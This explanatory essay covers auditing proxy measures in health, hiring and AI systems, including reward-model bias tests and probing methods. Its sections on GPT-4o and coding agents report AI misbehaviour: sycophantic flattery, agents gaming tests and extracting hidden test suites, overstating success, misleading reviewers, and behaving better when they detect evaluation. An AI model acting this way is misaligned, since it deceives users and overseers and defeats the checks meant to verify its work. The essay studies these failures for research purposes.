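The health algorithm's failure did not depend on redundant encoding, although that may have been present too, since insurance claims probably reveal something about race. In a hospital whose patients were all of one race, those who lived far from any clinic would cost less than equally ill patients who lived nearby, so an accurate cost predictor would rank them too low. This would be the same kind of error, but comparing races would not reveal it.

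The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The inputs were the same, and race could still be inferred from them just as well, so most of the gap must have come from the cost target.

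The retrained models also provide a real example of a hackable reward, as Skalse and colleagues define it. The 3% of patients ranked highest by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all costs and 10.5% of all active chronic illnesses. For the illness model, the figures were 12.1% and 14.8%. If the goal is to reach as much illness as possible and the proxy is to reach as much cost as possible, the cost model's selection scores higher on the proxy and the illness model's scores higher on the goal. It is unknown whether this was reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, because the audit had no data on how the hospital chose patients before it used the scores.

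The audit's main result does not show which features the algorithm relied on. If H is the number of illnesses and R the score, the audit measures

gap(r) = E[H | R = r, Black] − E[H | R = r, White]

This expression does not include the model's inputs. One model might rely on last year's spending and another on visits to specialists. If both are lower for Black patients than for equally ill White patients, the two models could produce the same gap at every score. The gap does mean that sicker patients lose places to healthier ones, which is harmful if the sickest benefit most, as the programmes assume. To trace the cause, Obermeyer and colleagues needed the algorithm's target, its inputs and enough data to train alternatives. Even with these, they identified the target as the cause but no particular input. Most commercial algorithms are proprietary, so outside researchers can rarely trace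 the cause even this far.

### Hiring tools

Redundant encoding is easier to see in the Amazon recruiting tool mentioned earlier, which the company abandoned. *Amazon Scraps Secret AI Recruiting Tool that Showed Bias Against Women* (Dastin, 2018) drew on five people familiar with the project. Since 2014, a team had been building programs to review CVs, and the tool rated applicants from one to five stars. It learned from CVs submitted over ten years, most of them from men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018). By 2015, Amazon knew that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral.

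Amazon's hiring tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's" and applicants from certain women's colleges, according to Goodman's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union. The tool also picked up subtler clues to gender through its 500 models, each of which handled a particular job and location and recognised about 50,000 terms. NYSSCPA's *Amazon Discards Computer Program for Vetting Resumes* (2018) reports that these models gave little weight to IT skills that most applicants shared, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". A developer could easily delete the word "women's", but deleting every verb that men use slightly more often would be much harder and would also remove information about what applicants had done.

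The evidence about Amazon's tool is much weaker than the hospital audit. It comes mainly from unnamed people, and Amazon published no figures on how many women received lower ratings than equally able men. Bias may not have been the only reason Amazon ended the project, since the technology was returning results "almost at random", according to Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). The tool also looked for resemblance to past applicants, which is a doubtful measure of ability even when applicants' sex is perfectly hidden. Goodman argues that software that looks for CVs like those in its training data is almost certain to reproduce the existing workforce.

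The current test case in the United States concerns Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, 2026, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*). He says that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the discrimination claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday also argues that California's civil rights laws do not cover the case, a claim the judge called "odd" (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

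The ruling lets the case continue but does not establish that the software discriminates. Mobley could observe his own rejections, but an outcome audit would need Workday's results for all applicants and a measure of how suitable each one was. Suitability is harder to measure because an employer learns how well someone does a job only after hiring them. The employer therefore has no job performance records for the people the software rejected, whereas the hospital had medical records even for patients with low scores. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving language models invented CVs with fixed qualifications, but this tests the models outside any employer's actual hiring process.

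### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-documented failure of an AI assistant in real use is an update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

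A small example with invented numbers shows how adding a signal can have this effect. Suppose that the total reward is

(1 − w) × main signal + w × user feedback

and that a flattering answer scores one point lower than an honest one on the main signal but two points higher on user feedback. The flattering answer earns more in total whenever w is above one third. Training then makes such answers more common, even though the main signal still penalises them as much as it did before.

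OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company did not report retraining the model without the new signal, a test that would have been comparable to Obermeyer and colleagues' experiment with prediction targets. OpenAI's account therefore suggests that the feedback signal probably contributed, but its role is less certain than the role of costs in the hospital study.

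Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, as did its A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small number of users trying the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and released the update because of users' positive reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

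The A/B tests were poor evidence because their measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the new reward signal used. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will do well in a test that counts them. Similarly, the health algorithm passed when the researchers checked it against costs. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), acknowledged that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

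### Coding agents that pass tests without doing the task

A coding agent is a language model that writes, edits and runs code with little supervision. Developers usually train and grade it with automatic tests, so it can earn a high score either by solving the problem or by exploiting the tests. For example, one OpenAI model's reasoning, recorded during training, included a plan to make a checking function "always return true". Unlike with a hospital's score, the cause of such a failure is often visible, because an investigator can read the code the agent changed.

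METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent models, especially OpenAI's o3, often exploited its evaluations. In one experiment, it varied the instructions for a task to speed up a training script. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results. The rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original instructions, 80% with a request not to cheat, 70% with a request not to reward hack, and 95% with a request to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. These rates are all multiples of five, which may mean that METR ran each version only a few times, so the differences between them deserve little weight. Still, unclear instructions are unlikely to explain the behaviour, since such direct requests made so little difference.

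Rates of reward hacking remained high in 2026. METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a standard software benchmark. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as retrieving a known solution instead of working one out.

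Developers also publish measurements of their own in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic produced one for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Some of its tests used impossible tasks, which have no honest solution, so an agent that appears to succeed must have exploited something. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card, gives these rates:

| Impossible task | Instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
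|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | No warning | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding problems | Warning against hacking | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's screen and menus | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's screen and menus | Warning against hacking | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model hacked less in every row and responded much more strongly to warnings. Later reports describe further improvement. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had completed a task. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff's work and found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour, a category that covers more than reward hacking. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November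 2026) gives early results from an outside benchmark on which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts and the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%.

These figures do not form a single trend, because the researchers counted different things. METR's 80% is a share of attempts at particular tasks, Cursor's 63% is a share of successes, and the rates on impossible tasks come from tests that an agent can pass only by hacking. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models hack more often. Models that do not hack on ordinary versions of a task may start doing so on harder ones.

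None of these rates measures how often users receive hacked code. The closest evidence in Rogero's review comes from Transluce, which examined transcripts of real coding sessions in August 2026. It found high rates of agents overstating their success and weakening the monitoring or review of their work. Nearly 2% of the transcripts contained flagrant or highly consequential cases.

### What could serve as the record of illness

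Recorded illnesses worked as a check on the health algorithm because they were close to what the programme was meant to address, the developers had not trained the algorithm to predict them, and the algorithm could not alter them. Several measures could serve as a similar check on AI assistants and coding agents, but each lacks at least one of these properties.

| System | Measure used in training | Separate check on the goal | Main weakness of the check |
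|---|---|---|---|
| Health algorithm | Patients' later costs | Recorded illnesses and laboratory results | Misses illness that nobody recorded |
| AI assistant | Reward signals, including users' immediate feedback | Expert review, or users' later outcomes | Review is subjective and outcomes arrive slowly |
| Coding agent | Tests that the code must pass | Hidden tests, or review of the code | An agent may find the tests or mislead the reviewer |

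Hidden tests are the most direct equivalent for code. The developer withholds some tests, and an agent that has solved the problem should pass them as well as the visible ones. Doing much worse on the hidden tests suggests that the agent exploited the visible ones, though a genuine but incomplete solution can have the same result. The method fails if the agent can access the hidden tests. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol placed exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite, and that on another task it extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. METR therefore did not consider its results for that model a robust measure of ability.

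Expert review can catch problems that nobody has written a test for, as OpenAI's testers partly did. But their impressions were vague, and the company had no rule for weighing them against favourable numbers. It has since committed to blocking releases based on such impressions even when A/B tests look good. Code reviewers can also be misled if they rely on the agent's own explanation. peralice at first took several of the benchmark's flags on Fable 5.2 for grader errors, because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. The code used different numbers from the ones the model had described.

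Later outcomes come closest to what users want. For a coding agent, these might include whether a program still works months afterwards or whether someone has to rewrite it. For an assistant, they might include whether someone was glad to have followed its advice. Such outcomes take time to collect, and OpenAI would have had to wait much longer for them than the few days it took to notice the GPT-4o problem. They also have many other causes. Obermeyer and colleagues faced a mild version of this problem, since the care programme might itself have improved patients' health, and they ran extra analyses to rule out a large effect. An assistant's influence on someone's life would be harder to separate from other causes.

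An AI model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, a weakness that the hospital's records did not have. On one task that peralice designed to tempt models, adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative, but Anthropic's own measurements also suggest that recognition matters. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that the company's system card for Mythos 5.2 reports signs in 43% of audit transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card gives little indication of how the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

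If models behave better when they recognise a test, developers' published rates will understate how often hacking happens in ordinary use. Auditing past sessions, as Transluce did, reduces this problem because the agent was doing real work at the time, much as the hospital had already scored its patients before the researchers studied them. The auditor must still judge whether each task was done properly, without an independent check comparable to a patient's laboratory results.

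## Counterfactual tests

In a counterfactual test, the tester changes one attribute of an input, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the output changes. If it does, the attribute caused the change. Unlike an outcome audit, this test doesn't require a separate record of the goal, such as which applicant or answer was better. That record is often missing for hiring tools and chatbots.

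### From job applications to prompts

Social scientists used the method on employers long before anyone used it on language models. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent invented CVs to employers who had advertised jobs in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They randomly gave each CV a White-sounding or an African-American-sounding name. According to Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring*, the researchers answered 1,300 advertisements with about 5,000 CVs between July 2001 and May 2002. CVs with White-sounding names received 50% more calls for interview, and the gap was about the same across occupations, industries and sizes of employer.

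An employer who received the same CV under two names would notice, so the study cannot show what any one employer would have done with the other name. But the study assigned names to CVs at random, so strong and weak CVs appeared under both kinds of name in similar proportions. A large difference between the averages must therefore come from the names.

The gap in calls between White and Black names depended on the quality of the CV. J-PAL, a research centre that summarises field experiments, reports that better CVs with White names received 30% more calls than weaker ones, while better CVs with Black names did not receive significantly more. A test that used only weak CVs would therefore have found a smaller gap.

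The design is simpler with a language model, because a tester can submit the same CV twice and change only the name. Karvonen and Marks used this design in 2025 to test models that screen job applicants, and other researchers have used names to look for bias in chatbots. Testing a reward model is simpler still, because it gives the same text the same score every time, so any difference between two scores comes from the edit.

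### Identity statements in front of identical answers

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, applied this fairness test to reward models. They put a short statement such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of an answer without changing the answer. Their main case study used a version of Llama 2 7B, an open language model, that they had trained as a reward model on replies from a Reddit legal advice forum. It picked the reply with more upvotes in 79% of pairs of replies.

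Given two copies of the same reply, the model chose the one that began "I am a woman." over the one with no statement in 98.8% of cases. It also chose "I am a man." over no statement in 93.0% of cases, so much of the first result is a preference for any statement of identity. Comparing the two statements directly isolates the effect of gender, and the model chose "I am a woman." in 90.5% of those cases.

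These percentages do not show how strong the preference is, because when two replies are otherwise identical, a bonus of a hundredth of a point decides the choice as reliably as a bonus of ten points. Kumar and colleagues therefore also added the statements to the start of two different replies and checked how often the model still picked the one with more upvotes.

| Statement before the better reply | Statement before the worse reply | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
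|---|---|---|
| None | "I am a woman." | −18.0 |
| "I am a man." | "I am a woman." | −9.2 |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a woman." | −0.1 |
| None | "I am black." | −15.2 |
| "I am white." | "I am black." | −10.2 |

Putting the same statement in front of both replies made almost no difference, so the extra words did not simply confuse the model. The effect of gender alone is closer to 9 points than to 18. The effect was larger on some other data. On data from a human resources forum, putting the man's statement before the better reply and the woman's before the worse one reduced accuracy to 47.1%, which is below chance.

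The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Models trained on any of four Reddit forums favoured women over men and tended to favour Black over white, the opposite of the racial bias in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study. Models trained on Anthropic's preference data, where machines wrote the answers, most favoured answers with no statement and tended to favour white over Black. The underlying language models had different patterns of preference before this training, and training on the same kind of data made the patterns similar, which suggests that the preference data was the main source of the bias.

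The result means something different for a reward model than for an employer, because nobody loses a job when a reward model gives an answer a lower score. Kumar and colleagues describe the statements as a diagnostic tool and accept that people do not usually write this way. They worry that a model this sensitive might also react to identity in a user's profile or earlier messages, which the experiment did not test.

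### Features that may deserve some credit

Stating a gender should not affect the score, so any effect is an error. Length and formatting are harder to judge because readers may have good reasons to prefer a longer answer or a list. For these features, a tester has to find out how much people care about them.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature they took 100 questions and had a language model write two answers to each that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair. The researchers then tested four reward models, along with three commercial language models acting as judges, and calculated two rates:

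- Skew is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the answer with more of the feature.
- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model and the majority of people disagree.

The reward models preferred the structured answer in 89.5% of pairs and the longer one in 60.1%. People preferred structured answers about as often as the models did, and miscalibration for structure was only about 15% despite the larger skew. For jargon and vagueness it was above 50%, meaning the models disagreed with people more often than they agreed. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% over the five features. Each feature had only 100 pairs, so any single rate could be off by around ten points through chance.

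The amount of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's, so the model tended to reward features that people mildly disliked. Its training data may explain part of this. When only one of two answers in that data contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time, a bias about as small as WebGPT's towards longer answers. The figure for list structure was 65.5%.

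Language models acting as judges preferred the more sycophantic answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about half. Testers often use such judges in place of people, so a test for sycophancy can itself be biased toward sycophantic answers.

### Why a rewritten answer is an imperfect counterfactual

Changing a name takes one word, but making an answer longer or vaguer means rewriting it, which changes other features too. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples, the short answer lists a healthier heart, stronger muscles and less stress as benefits of exercise. The longer version also suggests jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol. A model might prefer the longer version for its detail or technical vocabulary rather than its length.

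*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) introduced a correction for such unwanted changes, and Bharadwaj and colleagues used it to build their pairs. The correction improves on two simpler estimates.

The simplest way to estimate an attribute's effect on a reward model's scores is to compare the average scores of existing answers with and without the attribute, which Reber and colleagues call the naive method. This method can get even the sign of the effect wrong. Suppose a reward model gives an answer 1 point for being correct and deducts 0.1 for being long, and that 80% of the long answers and 40% of the short ones are correct. The long answers then average 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 points and the short ones 0.4, so the naive estimate is that length adds 0.3 points, when it actually subtracts 0.1.

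A better approach is to ask a language model to rewrite each answer, changing only the attribute, and then compare the rewrite with the original. But language models also correct typos and tidy up the prose without being asked, so the comparison mixes the effect of these edits with the effect of the attribute.

RATE adds a second rewrite, in which the language model takes the first rewrite and restores the attribute's original value. The tester then compares the two rewrites. The model has tidied the text in both, so the effect of the tidying should cancel out.

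The algebra shows when it does. Let W be 1 if an answer has the attribute and 0 if not, and let ξ stand for everything else that rewriting may change. Suppose that the reward is a sum, a(W) + e(ξ), leaving out whatever stays constant. For an answer that starts with W = 1, the two estimates are

One rewrite: R(original) − R(rewrite 1) = a(1) − a(0) + e(ξ₀) − e(ξ₁)

Two rewrites: R(rewrite 2) − R(rewrite 1) = a(1) − a(0) + e(ξ₂) − e(ξ₁)

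The true effect is a(1) − a(0). If the side effects of rewriting are the same on average in both directions, e(ξ₂) and e(ξ₁) cancel over many answers. The term e(ξ₀) comes from text that no language model has rewritten, so we have no reason to expect it to cancel.

Three texts from Reber and colleagues' experiments show how much this can matter. The estimates compare having the attribute with not having it.

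| Text | Attribute | Original score | Rewrite 1 | Rewrite 2 | Estimate from one rewrite | Estimate from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review full of typos | Starts with a vowel | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Answer about shooting games | Longer | 0.117 | 0.155 | 0.147 | +0.038 | +0.007 |
| Comment about the website Digg | Longer | 0.137 | 0.113 | 0.110 | +0.024 | −0.003 |

The film review comes from a test with a known answer, since starting with a vowel should not itself affect a review's score. The researchers added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. As they added more, the naive and one-rewrite estimates became increasingly negative, while the two-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. The other two rows use a different reward model with a smaller scale. In one, a single rewrite makes the effect of length look about five times as large, and in the other it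 reverses the sign. Results for single texts are noisy, though, and the method is meant for averages over thousands. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

On real reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects for length than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. This caution applies to figures such as the correlation of 0.72 between length and score that Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT, since longer answers may also have been better. But naive evaluation may not explain the whole effect, since Fein and colleagues still found problems with length when they measured biases in five high-quality reward models.

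RATE also depends on the two conditions in the algebra: rewriting must have the same side effects in both directions, and these must add to the reward independently of the attribute. If the language model adds facts whenever it lengthens an answer and removes them whenever it shortens one, the effect of those facts does not cancel, and the method counts it as an effect of length. The exercise answers seem to have this problem.

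### What to hold fixed

Fairness researchers have a more basic objection that better rewriting would not address. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) traces the usual test to a US court decision that the computer scientist Judea Pearl cites. Under this test, an employer discriminates if it would have acted differently had the employee been of another race and "everything else had been the same".

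Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the counterfactual model of discrimination is wrong because it treats race as something one could change while leaving a person, neighbourhood or school otherwise identical. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) similarly argues, about machine learning, that race affects people's other characteristics, so nobody can change it without changing those too.

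The result of a test can depend entirely on what the tester holds fixed. For example, a screening model might ignore names but add one point for a suburban address, which 60% of White applicants and 20% of Black applicants have. Swapping names has no effect on the score. Changing race from Black to White, along with the associated addresses, raises the score by an average of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points. Both calculations are correct, and no further data would show which measures discrimination. Kohler-Hausmann holds that calling an act discriminatory both describes it and judges it, so choosing between the calculations requires an account of what racial categories are and a moral theory of what is fair.

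One reply is that a name test changes only the race the employer perceives, not the applicant's race. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) challenges this version too, questioning whether the effect of perceived race is the same as "disparate treatment", the legal term for treating people differently because of their race. The effect of perceived race is also hard to isolate, because employers may infer social class from names. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for this in their study and found little evidence of it. The dispute matters in court because, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out, such studies can establish or discredit claims of discrimination.

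Another reply is to draw a causal diagram and count only the effects of race that travel along unfair paths. A tester might count the path through address but not the one through qualifications. A companion essay in Phenomenal World observes that this method still treats race as a switch at the top of the diagram. The tester must also decide which paths are fair, and Kohler-Hausmann says the test cannot avoid that moral judgement.

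The objection is stronger when a test finds no effect than when it finds a large one. Calling applicants with White-sounding names 50% more often than applicants with Black-sounding names and equivalent CVs is unfair under almost any theory of fairness. But a model that passes a name test may still treat Black applicants unfairly through their addresses, which the test does not check.

Much of this applies to helpfulness as well. An answer is helpful because of its content, so nobody can make it more helpful while holding the content fixed. Calling an answer helpful also evaluates it rather than only describing it. Thoroughness is similar, because a more thorough answer covers more points and usually has to be longer. If the tester holds length fixed, each point gets less space, and the test also measures the effect of that. Reber and colleagues note that an instruction to make an answer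 "more helpful" changes something different from an instruction to make it more helpful by adding relevant information, and they regard some such ambiguity as unavoidable.

Length is easy to measure, but it has no single effect on a reward model's score. A writer can lengthen an answer by repeating it, adding facts or hedging every claim, and the model may score these versions differently.

These problems are less serious when testing a reward model than when testing an employer. The reward model sees only text, and a tester can write every version of it, test each one separately and publish the instructions. The purpose of the test also helps the tester decide what to hold fixed. A developer mainly wants to know what a policy will learn to do, so the most useful edits are those a policy could make easily, such as padding an answer without adding information. Choosing these edits requires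 guessing how the policy will behave, and Reber and colleagues say it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivities affect the behaviour of a language model trained on it. The objection is therefore mostly a reason to specify the edit carefully when testing for length. It is harder to answer for helpfulness, but it also matters less there because developers want reward models to respond to helpfulness.

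### Cues that the test leaves in place

The main weakness of counterfactual tests for finding proxy features is that they change one cue and leave the others. Swapping the names on CVs would not have revealed that Amazon's recruiting tool favoured verbs more common on men's CVs, because the verbs would not have changed. Passing a name test is therefore a much weaker condition than counterfactual invariance, since a name is only one of the features that depend on the protected attribute.

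There is evidence that the cues a counterfactual test leaves unchanged also matter. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, White applicants with addresses in richer, better-educated or whiter neighbourhoods received more calls, according to J-PAL. Kumar and colleagues mention a study which found that reward models penalise African American Language. Adding a sentence such as "I am white." to the start of an answer does not change the dialect of the rest.

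A test that changes one cue can miss its effect when another cue is enough to produce the same score. Suppose a hiring model adds one point if a CV has a man's name or mentions a men's sports team. Changing the name of an applicant who played on such a team has no effect, although the model does use names. Similarly, if a reward model gives a bonus to any answer that is long or has headings, shortening an answer with headings doesn't remove the bonus. A tester would have to vary the cues together to find this. If each cue is either present or absent, the number of combinations doubles with each additional cue, so ten cues give 1,024 versions of every answer.

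### Searching for candidates automatically

All of these tests depend on someone suspecting the right feature. The list of known biases in reward models is still growing. In 2026, Fein and colleagues added a bias towards the styles of particular models and another involving the order of answers. Researchers have started to use language models to propose features to test.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, searched for features that a reward model scores highly but a good judge rates poorly. They showed a language model sets of answers with their scores and asked it which features the high-scoring answers had in common. They did not tell the model that they were looking for biases, so that it would not just repeat known ones. Other language models then rewrote answers to include or exclude each candidate feature. The researchers kept the candidates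 that raised the reward but lowered the evaluation from a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked for variations on them, and repeated the process.

The search of Skywork-V2-8B, which at the time led a standard ranking of reward models, covered 20 topics and produced 17 final candidate preferences, of which 10 passed a statistical test on new prompts. The strangest, which a person would be unlikely to think of, was a preference for three spaces between words in answers to political questions. The search started from a single typo in one of the sampled answers and moved from typos to repeated words, then to extra spaces and finally to triple spaces.

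In a separate test of another candidate, invented quotations, the researchers added false but plausible details to answers about events that never happened. These details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, although the judge preferred the false version only 15.6% of the time.

The search also showed that the choice of prompts can hide an effect. List formatting raised the reward by 2.30 points on requests for how-to guides. On a broad mixture of prompts, the increase was only 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, so a test on the mixture alone would have missed the effect.

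Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their rewrites may have changed more than the intended feature, and that the search can propose only features present in some of the sampled answers. The judge is another limitation, because the search will discard a bad feature if the judge favors it as much as the reward model does. The commercial judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested had this problem with sycophancy. Some of the 10 confirmed biases are debatable. One is a tendency to reward answers that suggest professional help to a user distressed by a conspiracy theory, which many people would think sensible.

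He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to compare two answers and directly suggest features that might explain why one scored higher. To check a suggestion, another language model adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its reward, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower that answer's reward. The researchers then used the suggestions that passed both checks to train the first model further.

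Requiring both checks gives some of the protection of a double rewrite. If rewriting always fixes typos and this raises the reward, a false suggestion may pass the check that adds the feature but should fail the one that removes it. On one reward model, 48.4% of the trained explainer's suggestions passed both checks, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o and 21.1% for an older method that chose from a fixed list of attributes. If every edit had an even chance of raising or lowering the reward, about 25% would pass by luck.

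From 50 pairs of answers scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six suspicious preferences:

- padding
- polished or prestigious wording
- repeating the user's own details back
- covering neighbouring topics
- more assertive wording
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty

Several of the six biases are more specific than "length" or "confidence", which makes them easier to test. For example, one rewrite changed "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%", which is more formal but means the same. Training the reward model on counterfactual pairs based on the six biases raised its score on a reward-hacking benchmark from 70.2 to 78.7. An equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the improvement did not depend on knowing the biases.

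A fairness auditor could adapt the same kind of search to find proxies for a protected attribute. A language model could propose edits to CVs, and the auditor could keep the edits that change a hiring model's score. The auditor could then check whether the features involved are more common in one group of applicants. This might well have found the verbs that Amazon's hiring model favoured. The method would require data on applicants' race or sex, and it would work poorly where a model combines hundreds of weak clues, because editing any one of them would barely change the score.

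## Probing and editing internal representations

A hiring model that uses hundreds of weak clues to someone's sex may combine them in an internal representation. If so, an auditor could look for the combined result there instead of editing the clues one at a time. Fairness researchers developed methods for finding and removing such information, and others have since applied them to reward models and coding agents.

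### Fitting a probe

A language model converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and computes a new list at every layer. Each list of d numbers is a point h in d-dimensional space. A probe is a simple classifier, or a single direction in that space, used to detect a concept from h.

The simplest way to find a direction is to collect activations for texts that have the concept and for texts that lack it, average each group and subtract:

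p = (average h with the concept − average h without it) / (length of that difference)

The division gives p a length of 1. A new text's score is p·h, the sum of the products of the matching entries of p and h.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the average was (5, 2) for long answers and (2, −2) for short ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the probe p = (0.6, 0.8). The long average scores 4.6 on this probe and the short average scores −0.4. A new answer at (4, 3) scores 4.8, so the probe would classify it as long.

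Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Removing a concept

Once there is a direction, removing the concept takes one more step, which subtracts the part of h that lies along p:

h_new = h − (p·h)p

The answer at (4, 3) moves to (1.12, −0.84), which scores zero on the probe. The long and short averages both move to (2.24, −1.68). Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that when two groups have the same average, no linear classifier trained on them can do better than always guessing the groups' overall shares. A nonlinear classifier still might. For instance, if long answers were widely scattered and short ones tightly clustered around the same average, it could tell them apart by their distance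 from that average.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) is an older and more thorough procedure. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) developed it to remove protected attributes from text representations. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, projects the activations so that this classifier no longer works, and repeats both steps on the result. One round is often not enough, because several directions can each partly reveal the attribute. The classifier's direction also may not match the difference between the groups' average activations, so those averages may still differ after the first projection.

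Later researchers questioned whether INLP's repeated projections are worthwhile. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection based on averages. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and caused less change in the similarities between unrelated words, although INLP did better on one standard test of biased word associations. *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that each projection shrinks the representation, eventually to nothing, and proposes using the gradients of a nonlinear classifier instead.

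### Information that a model has but does not use

A successful probe shows that a model has information about an attribute. In Tschantz's terms this is capacity, and a fairness complaint usually needs use as well. The difference is easy to see in a reward model whose last step is a weighted sum of its final activations, R = w·h + b. Removing direction p from those activations changes the score to

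R_new = R − (p·h)(w·p)

The factor w·p is the direction's weight in the score. If w is (1, 0.5), then w·p is 1, and removing the direction lowers the score of the answer at (4, 3) by 4.8 points. If w is (0.8, −0.6), then w·p is 0, and removing the direction doesn't change the score, even though the probe predicts length just as accurately.

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known example of networks extracting unexpected information. Networks trained to identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists cannot do, reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99. Obvious explanations such as body-mass index accounted for little of this performance. So even if a hospital deletes race from its records, a model can still learn it from the images. But these networks were trained to predict race, so their success does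 not show that a network trained to detect pneumonia would use it.

A probe trained to predict one attribute may also rely on others that correlate with it. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tested whether models could predict age, sex and race from ultrasound videos of the heart. The models could predict age and sex, including at other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate, transferred poorly, and seemed to rely on other characteristics that differed between the racial groups in the data. Removing a "race" direction from such a model might also remove medical information.

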